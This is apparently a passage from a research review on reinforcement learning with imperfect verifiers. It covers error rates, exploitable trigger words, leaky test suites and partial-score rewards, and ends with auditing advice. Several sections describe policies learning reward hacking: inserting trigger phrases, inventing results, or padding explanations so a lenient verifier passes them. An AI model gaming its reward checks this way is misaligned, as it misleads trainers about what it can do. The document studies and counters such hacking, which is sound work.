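*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while flipping the true verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems. The table gives the average scores for the 25% example and the model's accuracy after training with the same error rates.

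| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Right rollout, relative to mean | Wrong rollout, relative to mean | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.525 | −0.175 | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.075 | +0.025 | 0.16% |

The model learned when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when it was slightly negative. Part of that loss may have come from the trainer giving zero reward to responses that reached the length limit, which adds false negatives.

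For a single prompt, Rad and colleagues describe the probability $w$ of a wrong answer under GRPO with the equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If $J$ is positive, $w$ eventually falls to zero, so they argue that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate.

However, the delay grows as the model improves. If both error rates are 25%, the equation implies that cutting $w$ from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with perfect verdicts, and cutting it to 1% takes nearly five times as long. A run of fixed length can therefore end with lower accuracy. With a KL penalty, $w$ settles above zero, at a level that depends on $J$, no matter how long training lasts.

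$J$ also doesn't fully determine the speed. At $J = 0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives.

### The same error rate with different results

Three verifiers could each have a false positive rate of 10% when training starts, meaning that they accept 10% of wrong responses. One accepts wrong responses at random. Another accepts every response to a tenth of the questions, right or wrong. A third accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, which initially appears in 10% of the wrong ones.

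Training can't change how often the random errors occur. GRPO gets no training signal from the questions where every response passes. But the policy can learn to use the phrase in every response, which raises the third verifier's false positive rate to 100%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors *systematic* if they depend on properties of the question or response other than whether the response is right. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

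Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and introduced one kind of error at a time. The accuracy figures in the table come from Gupta and Joshi's summary, which gives 85.6% for training with a correct verifier.

| Verifier error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
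| Accepts answers close to the true value | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any response with a word that fits a normal solution | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word that leads to a bad method | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, so the reward gave the model little incentive to become more exact. The two trigger words had different effects because each prompted a different style of answer. One led to ordinary worked solutions, while the other led the model to write code it couldn't run and invent the result.

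Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to responses containing a trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training.

Models ended up less accurate when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start. The reward apparently pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

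False negatives did less harm, even when they were very common. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

### Errors tied to certain questions

A weak test suite for code accepts the same faulty program every time, but only for its own task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of weak suites by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from MBPP. Zhang trained one version with rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and another with rewards from an extended set of about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

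Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extended tests. Zhang then used the extended tests to score both versions on other tasks, where the version trained with the extended tests was only 0.20 points more accurate (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

The errors were heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and flagged the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. That share didn't grow over 400 steps, or in 800-step runs with two other model families, although for one of those families a modest rise could easily have gone undetected.

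The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. Zhang found that only 48% of the false positives were definitely faulty programs, and many of the rest had failed because of defects in the extended tests. The experiment gives good evidence that these particular leaks did little harm to small models in short runs. Larger models may be better at finding and using such leaks.

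Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the damage from a verifier's errors depends on how many prompts it accepts the same wrong answer on. This would explain why these errors stayed contained when a trigger word could ruin a model. All prompts share the model's weights, so accepting the answer on one prompt makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. In a simplified case, the net effect has the sign of $u - \bar{V}$, where $u$ is the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts the wrong answer and $\bar{V}$ is the share of all rollouts that pass. A wrong answer accepted on 80% of prompts therefore spreads while the pass rate is 50%, but becomes less common once the pass rate exceeds 80%.

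Li and colleagues tested the effect of verifier errors with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, these accepted wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the model's rewarded responses. When every problem had a different one, their share fell to 2.5% after training, and accuracy was 97.4%. When all the problems had the same one, their share rose to 16.0%, and accuracy was 84.0%.

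The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it isn't clear evidence of a rise. With a larger learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs. The evidence that an error is more harmful when it is shared across prompts is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact threshold.

### When partial scores cannot change the vote

A verifier can't correct a wrong majority if it passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. If both pass with probability $t$ and a pass has weight $\omega$, the weighted total for an answer with $n$ rollouts averages $n(1 + (\omega - 1)t)$. The ratio between the wrong answer's total and the right answer's is then

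$$\frac{n_W(1 + (\omega-1)t)}{n_R(1 + (\omega-1)t)} = \frac{n_W}{n_R}$$

If the verifier passes wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, weighting votes by its verdicts doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose 50 rollouts give the wrong answer, 30 give the right one, and half of each pass. Giving each passing rollout a weight of $\omega = 5$ changes the totals from 50 and 30 to 150 and 90, so the wrong answer still wins by the same ratio. The rule $a \cdot s^\alpha$ has the same problem, because equal scores multiply both answers' agreement by the same factor for any $\alpha$. Adding the score to the agreement doesn't help either, since both answers gain the same amount.

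Chance differences in the number of passes don't help either. If five rollouts give the wrong answer, three give the right one, and each passes with probability one half, the right answer gets more passes about 14% of the time. But the wrong answer would get more passes just as often if the counts were reversed.

A verifier's effect on a vote depends on its pass rates for that particular question. A verifier with a $J$ of 0.8 on three quarters of the questions and −0.4 on the rest has an average $J$ of 0.5, but on that last quarter it passes wrong answers more often than correct ones. Giving it more weight makes the votes on those questions worse.

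### Why a verifier from the same model shares its errors

A verifier is most likely to pass wrong answers as often as correct ones, or more often, when it comes from the same model as the policy, because its checks can repeat the mistakes in the answers. If two independent checks each accept a wrong answer 20% of the time, both accept it 4% of the time. If the checks make the same mistakes, both accept it 20% of the time, so the second check catches no additional errors.

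Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a related trade-off across about 150 verifiers in robotics: the easier a verdict is to obtain, the less we can learn about the task from a high score.

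Zhang compared how well two frontier models recognised faulty programs that had passed weak tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated a small model's faulty programs from good ones with an AUROC of 0.89, but the AUROC was only 0.62 when it judged its own programs. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the figures were 0.79 and 0.64. When each judged the other's programs, the AUROC stayed between 0.59 and 0.64. The frontier models' programs were therefore hard for both models to judge, and the experiment didn't show whether a model has extra difficulty judging its own.

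### Better answers are harder to check

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with 15 models that each solved problems and checked solutions without an answer key. Verifiers caught a smaller share of the errors that stronger models made. They also rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems, but difficulty didn't consistently change how well they caught wrong ones.

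Gupta and Joshi cite figures from this study showing that a verifier rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak generators but 17% of those from strong ones. A 17% rejection rate means a false positive rate of 83%, so $J$ is positive only if the verifier accepts more than 83% of correct responses. Correct responses were rejected 49.0% of the time on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

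These results compare different models and don't track one model as it trains. A policy in training might improve without its remaining errors becoming harder to detect. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a verifier's error rates will stay the same throughout training.

### Partial scores as targets

A policy that gets partial credit for incomplete work can learn to earn that credit without finishing the work. If nine of ten tests cover only simple cases, a program that handles only those cases scores 0.9, while a nearly correct general solution with one common bug might score 0.4. Such gaps in tests are common. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, another set of Python problems, to 80 times their original number, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

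In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a task where they could calculate the true score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation cites all the features of the request needed to explain the decision, and no others.

One of their partial scores checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features could never lower it. If three features matter, citing exactly those three gives a true score of 1, while citing eight features that include them gives 0.55, the harmonic mean of 3/8 and 1. Both explanations get the maximum partial score.

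With the partial score as the reward, the model learned to cite about eight features. The partial score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. When the reward depended only on whether the model named the right decision, almost every response earned it, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal.

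In ten further runs with other models and settings, the partial score always led to a lower true score than the exact reward did. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs, but its size varied too much to predict.

Scores for individual reasoning steps can reward style in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on such scores that lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its responses. Another policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when the step scores were its only reward.

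### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports on training Qwen3-8B on MBPP with every test result reversed in a random share of groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the 0.890 from clean training. The 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better, so a somewhat larger loss is possible. At 30%, the average score was 2.0 points lower than with clean training.

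Flipping all the results in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability $h$, the average update is $(1 - 2h)$ times the clean one, so when $h$ is 20%, the average update has 60% of its clean strength. Flipping individual test results lowered the best score more than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.854 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

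Errors by a real judge could be worse. When a 4-billion-parameter judge predicted the test results, the score peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. There was only one run with each judge.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Zhu and Kang argue that the supposedly all-wrong labels in earlier work included some right ones. After removing these, they found that models trained on wrong labels did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean ones. Human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% on turning questions into database queries. Newer training algorithms did no better than basic GRPO.

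Gupta and Joshi argue that the two sides studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so wrong rewards tended to cancel out. Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as their wrong mathematics labels, which rewarded the same mistake every time, much as a persistent wrong majority does.

This explains most, but not all, of the conflict. Zhang's test suites also rewarded the same faulty programs every time, without measurable harm to accuracy elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% random flips, although the corresponding $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B coped with 40%. The outcome also depends on the model, the length of training and how many prompts reward the same mistake.

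Advice on which errors to avoid is less settled. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the recommendation to prioritize precision, but Plesner and colleagues say in their revised paper that their experiments can't show this. In their test of unequal error rates, swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves the distribution of GRPO updates unchanged, apart from penalties for bad formatting.

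### What to measure during training

The most useful measurement is a trusted check on a random sample of the policy's latest rollouts. It gives the false positive and false negative rates, and therefore $J$, on the responses the verifier now judges. Trainers should also break these rates down by question or task type, since a good average can hide a group of questions with a negative $J$.

One early audit isn't enough. If a trigger appears in 1% of wrong rollouts, a random sample of 100 of them misses it 37% of the time, yet the policy may later use it in nearly every response. Repeated audits also find ordinary leaks. In Zhang's experiment, programs written during training exposed faults in 74 test suites that had looked sound in the initial audit. Repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the rewarded false positives.

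It also helps to record how verifier errors affect GRPO's advantages. In 11.9% of Zhang's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO gave positive advantages only to programs that failed the stricter tests. A growing number of groups with identical rewards can mean either that the policy has mastered the task or that it has learned to satisfy the verifier without solving the task.

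When there isn't time to fix every verifier error, errors on wrong answers that the model already gives across many prompts should be fixed first. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

If a trusted verifier is available but takes more resources to run, using it for some training steps can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that using it on every tenth step was enough to overcome most plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and the policy still produced the trigger in most cases.
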